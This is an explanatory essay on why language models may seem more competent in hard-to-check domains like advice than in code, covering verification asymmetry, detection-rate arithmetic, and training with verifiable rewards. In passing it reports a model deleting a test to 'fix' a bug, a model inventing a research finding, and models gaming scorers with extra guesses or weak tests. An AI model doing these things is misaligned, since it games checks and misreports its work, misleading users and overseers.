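# Hard-to-check domains and the illusion of competence in language models

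## What makes an answer hard to check?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People ask these programs to fix code, explain a blood test, draft a contract or say whether to apologise to a friend, and some of the replies can be checked much sooner than others. A *hard-to-check domain* is a field in which finding out whether an answer was right is slow, expensive, disputed or impossible. The worry is that users will not notice a model's errors in such domains and will think it is better than it is, which would be an illusion of competence. This is a hypothesis, and its rival is that models really are good at giving advice and the users they impress have judged them correctly.

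Suppose a user asks a model for a function that sorts customer orders by date. She then asks for advice about her sister, who hasn't answered her calls since they argued over their mother's care. Both replies arrive within a minute, in the same fluent and helpful tone.

She pastes the function into her program and runs it. If the syntax is wrong, she gets an error message at once. If the function runs but sorts the dates as plain text, putting 10 March before 2 March, she sees a moment later that the list is out of order. A subtler fault, such as a crash on an empty list, might not show up until next week, when the program processes a customer with no orders. The crash would still make it clear that something went wrong.

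The model suggests that the user send her sister a short letter that apologises for her tone and leaves the question of their mother for later. She posts it. If the sister sends a cold reply after a fortnight, the letter may have been a mistake, or she might have been even colder without it, and a phone call on the first evening might have ended the quarrel. If the sister rings and they make up, the letter may have done it, or she may have been about to ring anyway. Either way, the user does not learn whether the advice was good, and she will probably go on judging it by how sensible it sounded when she read it.

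### Gell-Mann amnesia

Some programmers notice that they find fault with a model's code but admire the same model's answers about law, health or people. In *AI-generated code lacks common sense*, Max Patiiuk rates models as superhuman at the syntax of programming languages, but puts the elegance of their code at the level of a short beginners' course. He still sees them fix a bug by deleting the test that exposed it. He finds them more impressive in medicine, tax, law, finance and social rules, where he has little experience. He suspects that he knows too little about those fields to find the faults, and that a lawyer would judge the legal answers much as he judges the code. His blog post is one programmer's account, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is, and he wrote it while using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which their makers have since replaced.

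Patiiuk calls this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, a term the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) used in a speech to describe how people read newspapers. A reader who knows a subject well sees that an article about it has the facts wrong, sometimes with cause and effect reversed, then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann because the two had once discussed it and because, he said, dropping a famous name made both himself and the effect seem more important. The term does not come from a study, and Crichton had warned his audience that he would offer assertions without any factual support.

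It also assumes that quality is similar across subjects, which is in dispute here. Forgetting the errors on the physics page is a mistake only if the foreign page is about as bad. That is a fair guess for a newspaper, since the same editors work to the same deadlines. But a language model might really be much better at one subject than another, and Patiiuk gives reasons why it could be. He notes that much of law and medicine consists of finding the precedent or summarising the symptoms, and that models summarise text very well. He also wonders whether they are already superhuman in patience and empathy. His post therefore contains both the illusion hypothesis and the rival hypothesis that models really are better at some subjects.

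Whether a reader catches an error can depend on what the reader already knows. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a paper he had written with a colleague. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The paper was actually about poetry workshops on environmental change for community groups in Manchester and Bristol, and it did not measure memory. Illingworth caught the invention only because the work was his own; the summary read well, and the exact figure made it look checked.

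In *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, Julian King (2025) says he always has to correct the drafts that AI tools write for him on topics he knows. Yet he accepted a tool's claim that white rice flour was best for a gluten-free fish batter. His ignorance mattered less this time because he cooked the fish and found the batter crispy but a little bland. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of attitudes to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, also thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on familiar subjects, but they could only report the errors they had caught.

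People show the same blindness when they talk about jobs. In *GeLLMan amnesia*, Swizec observes that chief executives and engineers each think AI can replace the other. He thinks this is because any field looks simpler from a distance than it does up close, so an outsider does not know what a good answer would need to include.

### Verification asymmetry

The sorting function and the letter differ partly in how much effort they take to check. *Verification asymmetry* is the difference between the effort of producing an answer and the effort of checking it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) gives several examples. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about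 as much effort as checking the sum, because the checker has to redo the addition.

An answer can also take longer to check than to produce, as may happen when someone checks every statement in an essay. Anyone can propose in a moment that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether a population does better on that diet. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, marking a competition maths problem is trivial, and with a thorough set of test cases, nobody needs to read a program line by line. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI on it.

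Sudoku solutions and websites are easier to check than to produce, but John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), argues that the intuition that checking is generally easier comes from a biased sample. Most computer scientists believe that solving is often harder than checking for problems in the class NP. But NP consists roughly of the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show that checking is easier for problems in general. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can write such a program, but there is no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will halt.

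A commenter replied that the intuition comes from ordinary working life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. On this view, Wentworth's example shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge. A customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a customer who gets a program that may or may not halt can send it back.

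Wentworth answered that the trouble starts when somebody looks for work that will get past the checker. Reviewing papers seems easy, he said, because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The commenter thought delegation requires only a fair chance of catching a problem. Once one person points out a security hole in a piece of software, others can usually confirm it, if need be by carrying out the attack. The commenter asked for examples of holes that people could not recognise even with help. Wentworth replied, with an argument that applies well beyond software, that if such flaws were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the shortage of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare.

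Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument to shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, he would find it bad in ways that he had missed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to do better. He contrasts this with the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which he attributes to his fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One reader reported the opposite experience, having mostly discovered good features when learning more about popular products.

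This dispute conflates two claims: that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and that checking is easy enough for the person who has to do it. The first may be true even when the second is false. The commenter has the stronger argument for delegated technical work, since a customer can refuse anything obscure and insist on a version that is easy to inspect. The user with the silent sister has no such version to ask for. She can get clearer advice, or advice with reasons, but she still won't know what effect the letter will have.

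### Five reasons

An answer can be hard to check for five different reasons, so effort alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Waiting, spending money or asking a specialist will help with some of these problems but not others.

Some answers are hard to check because their outcomes come late. Patiiuk contrasts a call to a non-existent function, which a programmer learns about immediately, with bad health advice, whose effects may become visible two decades later. Delay hurts experts as well as users. *Two Educational Contexts* (Caulfield, 2011) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that people acquire real expert intuition from long experience with good feedback on their mistakes, in surroundings regular enough to allow prediction. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment "kind" when the information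 people learn from closely matches the situation in which they will use it, and "wicked" when it does not. Someone who judges a model by the code it writes, and then relies on that judgment when asking about a lump in the neck, is learning in a wicked environment.

An outcome can arrive promptly without showing whether a choice was right, because nobody sees what the other choice would have brought. This is true of the sister's reply and of a cold that clears up after a remedy. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an industrial example: a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, it fails at launch, and the worker who made the backup connector cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was sound. Medicine partly solves this problem with randomised trials, which compare groups of patients to estimate a treatment's average effect, though not its effect on any one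 patient. Trials are expensive and easily compromised. Crichton closed his speech with the story of a doctor who struck up a conversation with a stranger in Frankfurt airport. The stranger turned out to be working on the same two-year drug study, and because its rules barred members of separate teams from meeting, the conversation put the study in danger.

An answer may also be definitely right or wrong, but only a few people can tell which. Illingworth's paper is an example, and so is a good deal of programming. Patiiuk complains that a model recommended an outside library because of a gap in how Node.js, a programming platform, watches folders for changes on Linux. The developers had closed that gap three years before he wrote. A program that followed the advice would still have run well. Patiiuk saw the mistake because he knew the tool's recent history, which suggests that programmers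 judge a model's code harshly partly because they are experts, and not only because code is quick to test. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* adds that judging work takes the same skills as doing it, so junior programmers are more at risk of accepting faulty code.

Consulting an expert helps only where experts agree. Where they disagree, consulting more of them may only give the user more conflicting opinions. More evidence can sometimes settle the disagreement, as it often has in medicine. People also disagree about verification itself, and one of Wentworth's readers found it funny that so many smart people differ on whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

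Finally, an answer may be hard to check because there is no fact for it to match. The same commenter on Wentworth's post asks which refrigerator is best for a buyer by the buyer's own long-term values, and says that even a perfect simulation of the buyer would not settle it, since neither what people say they want nor what they choose is quite the same as what they value. Another commenter replied that this differs from a hard calculation because nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it, even with unlimited computing power. If there is no fact, a model's answer could still be more or less helpful, or better or worse argued, but there would be no hidden error in it, so it would make no sense to say that the model only seems right.

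The word *unverifiable* is best kept for answers that nobody can ever check. A comparison of five domains shows that most hard-to-check answers can be checked by someone at some point.

| Domain | Late outcome | Unseen alternative | Rare expertise | Expert disagreement | No fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Rarely for a short function; months or more for a security hole | No: anyone can run both versions | For large or security-critical programs | Mostly over style and design | No |
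| Medicine | Hours to decades | Yes for one patient; trials give averages | Yes | Over some treatments | Seldom |
| Forecasting | Until the date in question | Only for "what if" forecasts | No, once the date has passed | Before the event | No, if the question is precise |
| Relationship advice | Days to years | Almost always | Unclear who the experts are | Often | In part: people want different things from a relationship |
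| Ethics | No outcome settles a principle | Yes, where consequences matter | Unclear who the experts are | Deep and old | Philosophers disagree |

Code is relatively easy to check only when there is little of it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because it might contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding them all. He adds that a bug is much easier to judge once a person or another model has pointed it out.

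Different parts of medicine belong in different parts of the table. In the passage that Caulfield quotes, Kahneman says that diagnosticians work in surroundings regular enough for intuition to work, while stock pickers do not. Yet Robin Hogarth, quoted in the blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*, uses the emergency-room physician as his example of someone who lacks good feedback, unlike the meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained. Both can be right about different doctors, so the claim that "models are good at medicine" is too broad to test.

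The main obstacle to checking a forecast is that the outcome is known only later, provided that the forecaster commits to something. A vague forecast can be hard to check even then. Crichton quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2002 saying that new tariffs were likely to raise the price of steel sharply, "perhaps as much as ten percent". A rise of nine percent would fit that, and so, at a stretch, would a rise of two. Relationship advice faces nearly every obstacle at once, but it usually has parts that can be checked, as do ethical questions. Whether a user ought to let their mother move into a home is a moral question, but the user can find out what the home costs and how long its waiting list is with a phone call.

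### Training and calibration

Checking answers matters to developers of language models as well as to users, because part of training depends on scoring answers. Developers first train a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, the training program shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automated system scores the model's answers and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

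In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, and use it to score far more answers than people could read. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for example by running a sorting function on a set of test lists or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the key. Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to set up this kind of training. No program can score a letter to a sister by whether it mends a quarrel, so for replies of that kind developers have to rely on the opinions of people, or of models standing in for people.

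*Calibration* is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. A model's stated confidence can be judged the same way. *User calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a model and the model's real accuracy. Measuring either kind of calibration requires *ground truth*, an accepted right answer to score other answers against. A researcher could run a hundred sorting functions and count the failures, but before scoring a hundred letters to silent sisters, the researcher would have to decide what counts as a failure.

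## How do unnoticed errors make a model look more capable?

Suppose the user with the silent sister keeps asking the same model for code and for advice, and tallies its successes and failures at each. She marks a failure when she notices that an answer was wrong, and counts every other answer as a success. Her tallies depend on both how often the model is right and how often she notices when it is wrong.

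Let p be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, and let d be the user's *detection rate*, the share of the model's errors that she notices. A share 1 − p of the answers are wrong and she notices a fraction d of those, so her failures come to (1 − p)d of all answers. Everything else looks like success:

apparent success rate = 1 − (1 − p)d

Suppose a model's code is right 90 per cent of the time and a user notices 95 per cent of the faults, while its advice is right 70 per cent of the time and she notices 10 per cent of the bad advice. These rates are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, as are all others in this section's examples unless they come from a named study.

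| | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, p | 90% | 70% |
| Detection rate, d | 95% | 10% |
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers she notices | 95 | 30 |
| Wrong answers she misses | 5 | 270 |
| Apparent success rate | 90.5% | 97% |

The advice is wrong three times as often as the code, yet it scores higher in her tally. She counted correctly, and she need not be gullible to get this result. Her tally overstates the model's accuracy by the share of answers that are wrong without her noticing. That share is (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the model's accuracy and d is the share of errors she notices. It is half a percentage point for the code and 27 points for the advice.

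The ranking does not always reverse. If the model is less accurate in domain 2 than in domain 1, domain 2 will still look better whenever

d₁ / d₂ > (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁)

For the order to reverse, the detection rate has to fall by a larger factor than the error rate rises. Here errors are three times as common in the advice, and the detection rate is lower by a factor of 9.5. If she noticed more than about 32 per cent of the bad advice, her tallies would put the two in the right order, though the advice would still look much better than it is.

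A low detection rate also hides changes in quality. If a new version of the model gave good advice only 50 per cent of the time, down from 70, its apparent success rate would fall only from 97 to 95 per cent. The same 20-point fall in the quality of its code would lower the apparent success rate from 90.5 to 71.5 per cent, and she would probably complain within a day.

All this assumes that she counts an answer as a success when she hears no more about it. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) studied people who received feedback on only some of their decisions. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task, rather than simply storing the outcomes they had seen. Later experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported the idea that people fill in a missing outcome with the one they think most likely. A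 user who expects good advice would then remember an unresolved case as good advice, as the formula assumes, while a sceptic might remember it as bad. Selective feedback did not impair performance in the 2007 study, so this habit is not always harmful.

### What silence is worth

The user might ask a narrower question about a single answer: given that she has noticed nothing wrong with it, how likely is it to be right? Among all the answers that raise no complaint, a share p are right and a share (1 − p)(1 − d) are errors she missed, so

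chance that it is right = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose a user asks a model to write a function and to advise her on a letter to her sister. The function has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a clean run cuts that to about 0.6 per cent. The advice has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and after a month in which nothing has obviously gone wrong, the chance is still 28 per cent. The lack of noticeable errors may feel the same to her in both cases.

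Doctors face this question when a test comes back negative. The test's negative predictive value is the chance that a person with a negative result doesn't have the disease. The formula for it in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* reduces to the one above if the test never gives a false positive. A negative result is reassuring only if the test would probably have found the disease. Likewise, if d is zero, the chance that an uncontradicted answer is right is p, the same as before she waited.

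The detection rate also depends on how long she has waited. Perhaps she would catch 70 per cent of the faults in a function within a minute and 95 per cent within a month, as customers with no orders and other odd cases turn up. If she has found no fault after a minute, the code is 96.8 per cent likely to be right, and if she has still found none after a month, it is 99.4 per cent likely. Waiting helps much less with the letter, because a cold reply next month will be as hard to interpret as one next week.

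### Correcting the tally

To allow for all this by discounting the advice, a careful user would have to know what share of the model's errors she catches. She can't work that out from her tally, because it leaves out the errors she missed. Suppose she notices that 3 per cent of the model's advice is wrong. If she catches half of all bad advice, the true error rate is 0.03 / 0.5, or 6 per cent, and the model is an excellent adviser. If she catches one piece in twenty, the rate is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60 per cent, and the model is usually wrong.

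Epidemiologists faced this problem in the spring of 2020. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) tried to estimate how many people had caught the virus, using the number of positive tests. By 6 April only 1.7 per cent of New York's population had taken a test. Without any assumption about everyone else, the lowest and highest possible infection rates were more than 98 percentage points apart. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were correct, that between 10 and 40 per cent of people with negative results had the virus anyway, and that untested people were no more likely to have had it than tested people, most of whom had symptoms or had been near a patient. Even with these assumptions, the infection rate could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 64.5 per cent.

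If the user looks up only the answers that strike her as odd, and those are wrong at least as often as the others, then their error rate is an upper limit on the error rate of the rest. But this fails if the model's errors look sounder than its correct answers. The invented 27 per cent in the summary of Illingworth's paper probably looked sounder than a correct statement that the paper had not measured memory would have.

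So far the user has never rejected a right answer, though real users do. She may throw out a sound function because she ran it on a corrupt file, or blame good advice for her sister's bad week. Let f be her false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that she takes for wrong. The formula becomes

apparent success rate = 1 − (1 − p)d − pf

Her tally can now also be too low, which happens if she rejects more right answers than she accepts wrong ones. She misses only 5 faulty functions in 1,000, so rejecting 6 of the 900 good ones would make the code look worse than it is. She misses 270 pieces of bad advice, so she would have to reject nearly 39 per cent of the good advice to make the advice look worse than it is. A few false alarms can therefore lead a programmer to underrate a model's code while barely changing how good its advice looks.

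False alarms also make the tally harder to correct. If q is the share of answers she rejects, then

true error rate = (q − f) / (d − f)

If q is 3 per cent, d is between 0.05 and 0.5, and the false-alarm rate f is 2 per cent, the true error rate is between about 2 and 33 per cent. If f could be anything up to 3 per cent, the range is zero to 60 per cent, with zero being the case where all her complaints are mistaken. If d equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the tally gives no information about the model's accuracy. Someone who rejects a tenth of the bad advice and a tenth of the good will reject a tenth of the total however accurate the model is.

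Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and it requires both rates. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. An earlier study compared the rapid test with a laboratory test and found that the rapid test detected 94.1 per cent of infections and gave a correct negative result for 96.9 per cent of uninfected people. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of good information about the two rates may be the main reason researchers seldom use the estimator. Advice about a sister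 can't be compared with a laboratory test in this way.

### Why experience does not cure the error

Longer use doesn't solve the problem. A longer record makes the user's tally more precise but no more accurate, because it still leaves out the errors she didn't notice. After ten pieces of advice she may have noticed one failure or none, but after ten thousand her tally will be very close to 97 per cent, and she will have far more reason to feel sure of it.

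Kahneman had spent his career documenting faulty intuitions, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about when experience produces good judgment, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that skilled intuition needs a regular environment and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in newborn intensive care have both. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, even if they can't at first explain how. Stock pickers lack a regular environment, because the market price already reflects whatever public information might have helped them.

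People still form judgments where these conditions fail, sometimes firmly. Kahneman and Klein write that those who succeed by luck are prone to an "illusion of skill". As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were worth almost nothing, but he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent the information is rather than on how good it is. This is worrying because a language model's answers are usually very coherent.

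*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a broad consensus that expertise in decisions appears only under particular conditions. The article synthesizes research on professionals, and a person deciding whether to believe a model is in a somewhat different position, but it is reasonable to think that judging a model's answers is a skill of this kind. The user has to learn which features of an answer go with its being right. She can do this with code, because she can form an opinion of an answer and then run the program. She may learn, for instance, that the model's short functions usually work and that its claims about recent software are often out of date. When she asks for advice, she still forms an opinion, but no clear result follows to show whether she was right. The patterns she learns may not last either, because developers keep replacing their models, and a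 weakness she has learned to watch for may be gone in the next version while a new one takes its place.

The programmer who also consults the model about law faces what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and neither they nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill stops. Feedback on the parts they do well builds confidence that spreads to the rest.

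In what Hogarth and colleagues call a kind learning environment, more experience helps even if the lessons are noisy. In a wicked one it may not, because something systematic has removed or distorted the lessons. Their example is a personnel manager who hires people with high test scores and never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed. Even a manager who knows that data are missing has no obvious way to correct for the gap. The user with her tally is arguably worse off, because she cannot list the errors she missed, while the manager can at least list the candidates he turned away.

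Feedback can also mislead when a prediction helps bring about the outcome that seems to confirm it. Hogarth illustrated a wicked environment with an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. A model's claims can seem correct for a similar reason. If a model tells a user that her sister wants to be left alone, and the user stops calling, the silence that follows will seem to prove the model right.

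People can also go on underestimating a model. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after an early bad result and so never discover that it was better than it seemed. A programmer who gives up on a model after a week of crashes won't find out that the next version is much better. Someone who asks a model for advice about people sees no such obvious failures, and so will go on consulting it.

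A user could protect herself if she knew whether the feedback she was getting was useful, but people seem to be poor at telling. In four experiments, *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) found them insensitive to whether feedback on outcomes was worth having. Without feedback, people may judge advice by their own opinions. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, whether or not the advisers were accurate, although their shifts in confidence did reflect accuracy to some extent. The pattern seems to carry over to language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learned which assistants to rely on only when shown the correct answers.

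### Three explanations of the same impression

The arithmetic shows that missed errors could make a model's advice look better than its code, but not that they do, because p and d are unknown and the user could get the same tallies in at least two other ways.

If missed errors make a model look more capable, people who know the correct answers should rate its advice lower than its users do, and the gap should be widest where users catch the smallest share of errors. Users should think less of the model once they learn which answers were wrong. Specialists should also be less impressed than laypeople by answers in their own field, and Patiiuk suspects a lawyer would report this.

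The rival explanation is that models really are better at advice. If so, independent scores should be close to users' own opinions, specialists should also be impressed, and people should trust the models about as much after seeing the results as they did before.

A third possibility is that people hold advice to a lower standard than code. Suppose that in both domains 40 per cent of answers are excellent, 50 per cent are useful but flawed, and 10 per cent are bad, and that the user sees every flaw. If she accepts only excellent code but is content with useful advice, she will judge 40 per cent of the code acceptable and 90 per cent of the advice, even though the model is equally good at both. Her standards may be reasonable, because a slightly clumsy letter may still end a quarrel, while a slightly wrong sorting function puts orders in the wrong sequence. If this explanation is right, pointing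 out the flaws should make little difference to her opinion, because she already knew about them or doesn't mind them. Asking her to apply the same standard to both domains should change it.

An experiment with AI systems simpler than language models suggests that people's opinion of a system can rise even when few of its errors go unnoticed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a system that supposedly found faces in photographs. It was right 80 per cent of the time in each of three rounds, but people's estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the last. Other participants reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. It was also right 80 per cent of the time in every round, but estimates of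 its accuracy rose, and the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the study with the passages in varying orders. The researchers think people came to accept the system's reasoning because there is no single correct list of the most relevant words.

Missed errors can explain little of that rise, since the analysis left out anyone who recognised fewer than three quarters of the system's errors. The rise fits better with people relaxing their standards, but the comparison between the two tasks is loose. Whether a passage comes from a history book and whether a photograph contains a face are both questions of fact, and the tasks differed in other ways, including the number of items in a round. Some older findings also count against the idea that people are generally more lenient with machines in matters of taste. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) cites research in which people preferred human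 judgment to an algorithm's for recommending jokes.

Telling users about specific errors would help to show whether they had missed those errors or had low standards. Separating missed errors from real quality requires ground truth or a good substitute for it, which hard-to-check domains lack. More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. If the model's advice were right 92 per cent of the time and its code 90 per cent, with the same detection rates as before, the advice would look 99.2 per cent successful and the code 90.5 per cent. The user would be right that the advice was better, but would see a lead of almost nine percentage points when the real lead was two.

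## Are models really weaker where answers are hard to check?

The user can't tell from her tallies how accurate the model is at code or at advice, but the way developers train models gives her a reason to expect its advice to be worse than its code. Developers can have a program score millions of answers to maths and coding problems, but they have no comparable way to score a letter to a sister. If that kind of training accounts for most of what the best models can do, then models are weaker where answers are hard to check, and users overrate advice that looks as good as the code.

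### How RLVR works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a model that can already write passable answers and problems that a program can mark. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 48,000 maths problems and a common training method. At each step, the training program picks 512 problems and the model writes 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A marking program scores each final answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, the score is the share of ten tests that the code passes.

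The training program then compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The program adjusts the model's numbers to make the four right answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely, by amounts that depend on those differences. Nobody marks the reasoning before the final answer, but ways of reasoning that tend to end in right answers still become more common, because they appear more often in the answers that the program makes more likely.

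If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pang and Wang (2026) filter out such groups in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. RLVR therefore works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

Scoring has to be quick because training uses so many answers. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 steps, which used more than 1.6 million answers. Someone who spent one minute marking each answer would need over 13 years of full-time work.

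The check also has to be reliable, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the tests for a sorting function never include an empty list, a function that crashes on one still gets full marks. Pang and Wang asked a model for several solutions to each puzzle and had to stop it from scoring well by submitting a long list of guesses. Under their rule, a model that is asked for two solutions and submits ten, two of them right, scores 20 per cent. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to operate software through its windows and menus, requires every automatic check to return 0 at the start of a task and 1 on a finished example. A second stage tests whether the check captures the instruction. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work, because the instruction, the starting point and the check all have to agree.

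For writing, as *Writing-Zero* (2025) explains, developers still mostly rely on the preference models used in RLHF.

### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check. From this, Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task easy to check, and the letter does badly on all of them.

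| Wei's condition | Sorting function | Letter to a sister |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only roughly |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | Weeks, if it is possible |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | No: she can send only one first letter |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, with thorough tests | No: the reply depends on much else |
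| Solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed | Yes, by tests passed | Only by opinion |

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing and testing many candidates. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of this sort within a few years. He also expected a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

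Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models. Models have kept solving them since he wrote. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host says that models now reach the top of most benchmarks within months. But Wei notes that a benchmark would be unlikely to become popular if it failed any of his first four conditions. Researchers have therefore mostly measured AI on tasks that are easy to check, so solved benchmarks are strong evidence about AI's ability on those tasks but weak evidence about its ability on others.

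The law also concerns how easily developers can train a model on a task, which is different from how well the model ends up doing it. Before anyone scores its answers, a model is trained on many letters, novels and advice columns, and it may learn a good deal about quarrels from them.

### Mathematics and software in late 2026

The half of Wei's prediction about easy-to-check tasks has held up very well. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and produced versions of the proofs that a computer can check. These versions are written in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but the check is mechanical, so a persuasive style doesn't help a proof pass.

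The same has happened in software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance. The agents then completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, and in one project they came close to beating, or had already beaten, a large commercial program in some respects. The result also had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

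Greenblatt estimates that, as of March, publicly available models could complete half of the easy-to-check software tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years, if the tasks didn't require new ideas. On the more varied tasks that the evaluation group METR uses, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of those that would take a person about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Greenblatt had expected the task length to be about 4 times longer for easy-to-check tasks than for METR's, and now estimates that it is around 20 times longer, which would be about six working weeks.

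He thinks a model benefits in two ways when a task is easy to check. Developers can train it on the task, and the model can write and run tests as it works and fix whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He thinks the second advantage matters more, because performance drops a lot between tasks the model can easily check itself and tasks that only developers can easily score during training, and drops less between those and tasks nobody can easily score. If he is right, a model writing the letter is at a disadvantage however its developers trained it, because it can't send the sister five drafts and keep the one that works.

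A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thinks models can manage the very long projects mainly because the work could easily be split among a large team whose members know little about the whole. This explanation is hard to separate from ease of checking, since a project with clear tests for each part is usually also easy to divide.

Models have improved sharply in accounting as well as in software. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its own benchmark. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37 per cent, and that most attempts took them between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models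 had scored below the average accountant. The test had only four tasks, all well defined, but the lead is large.

### What is left of the opening observation

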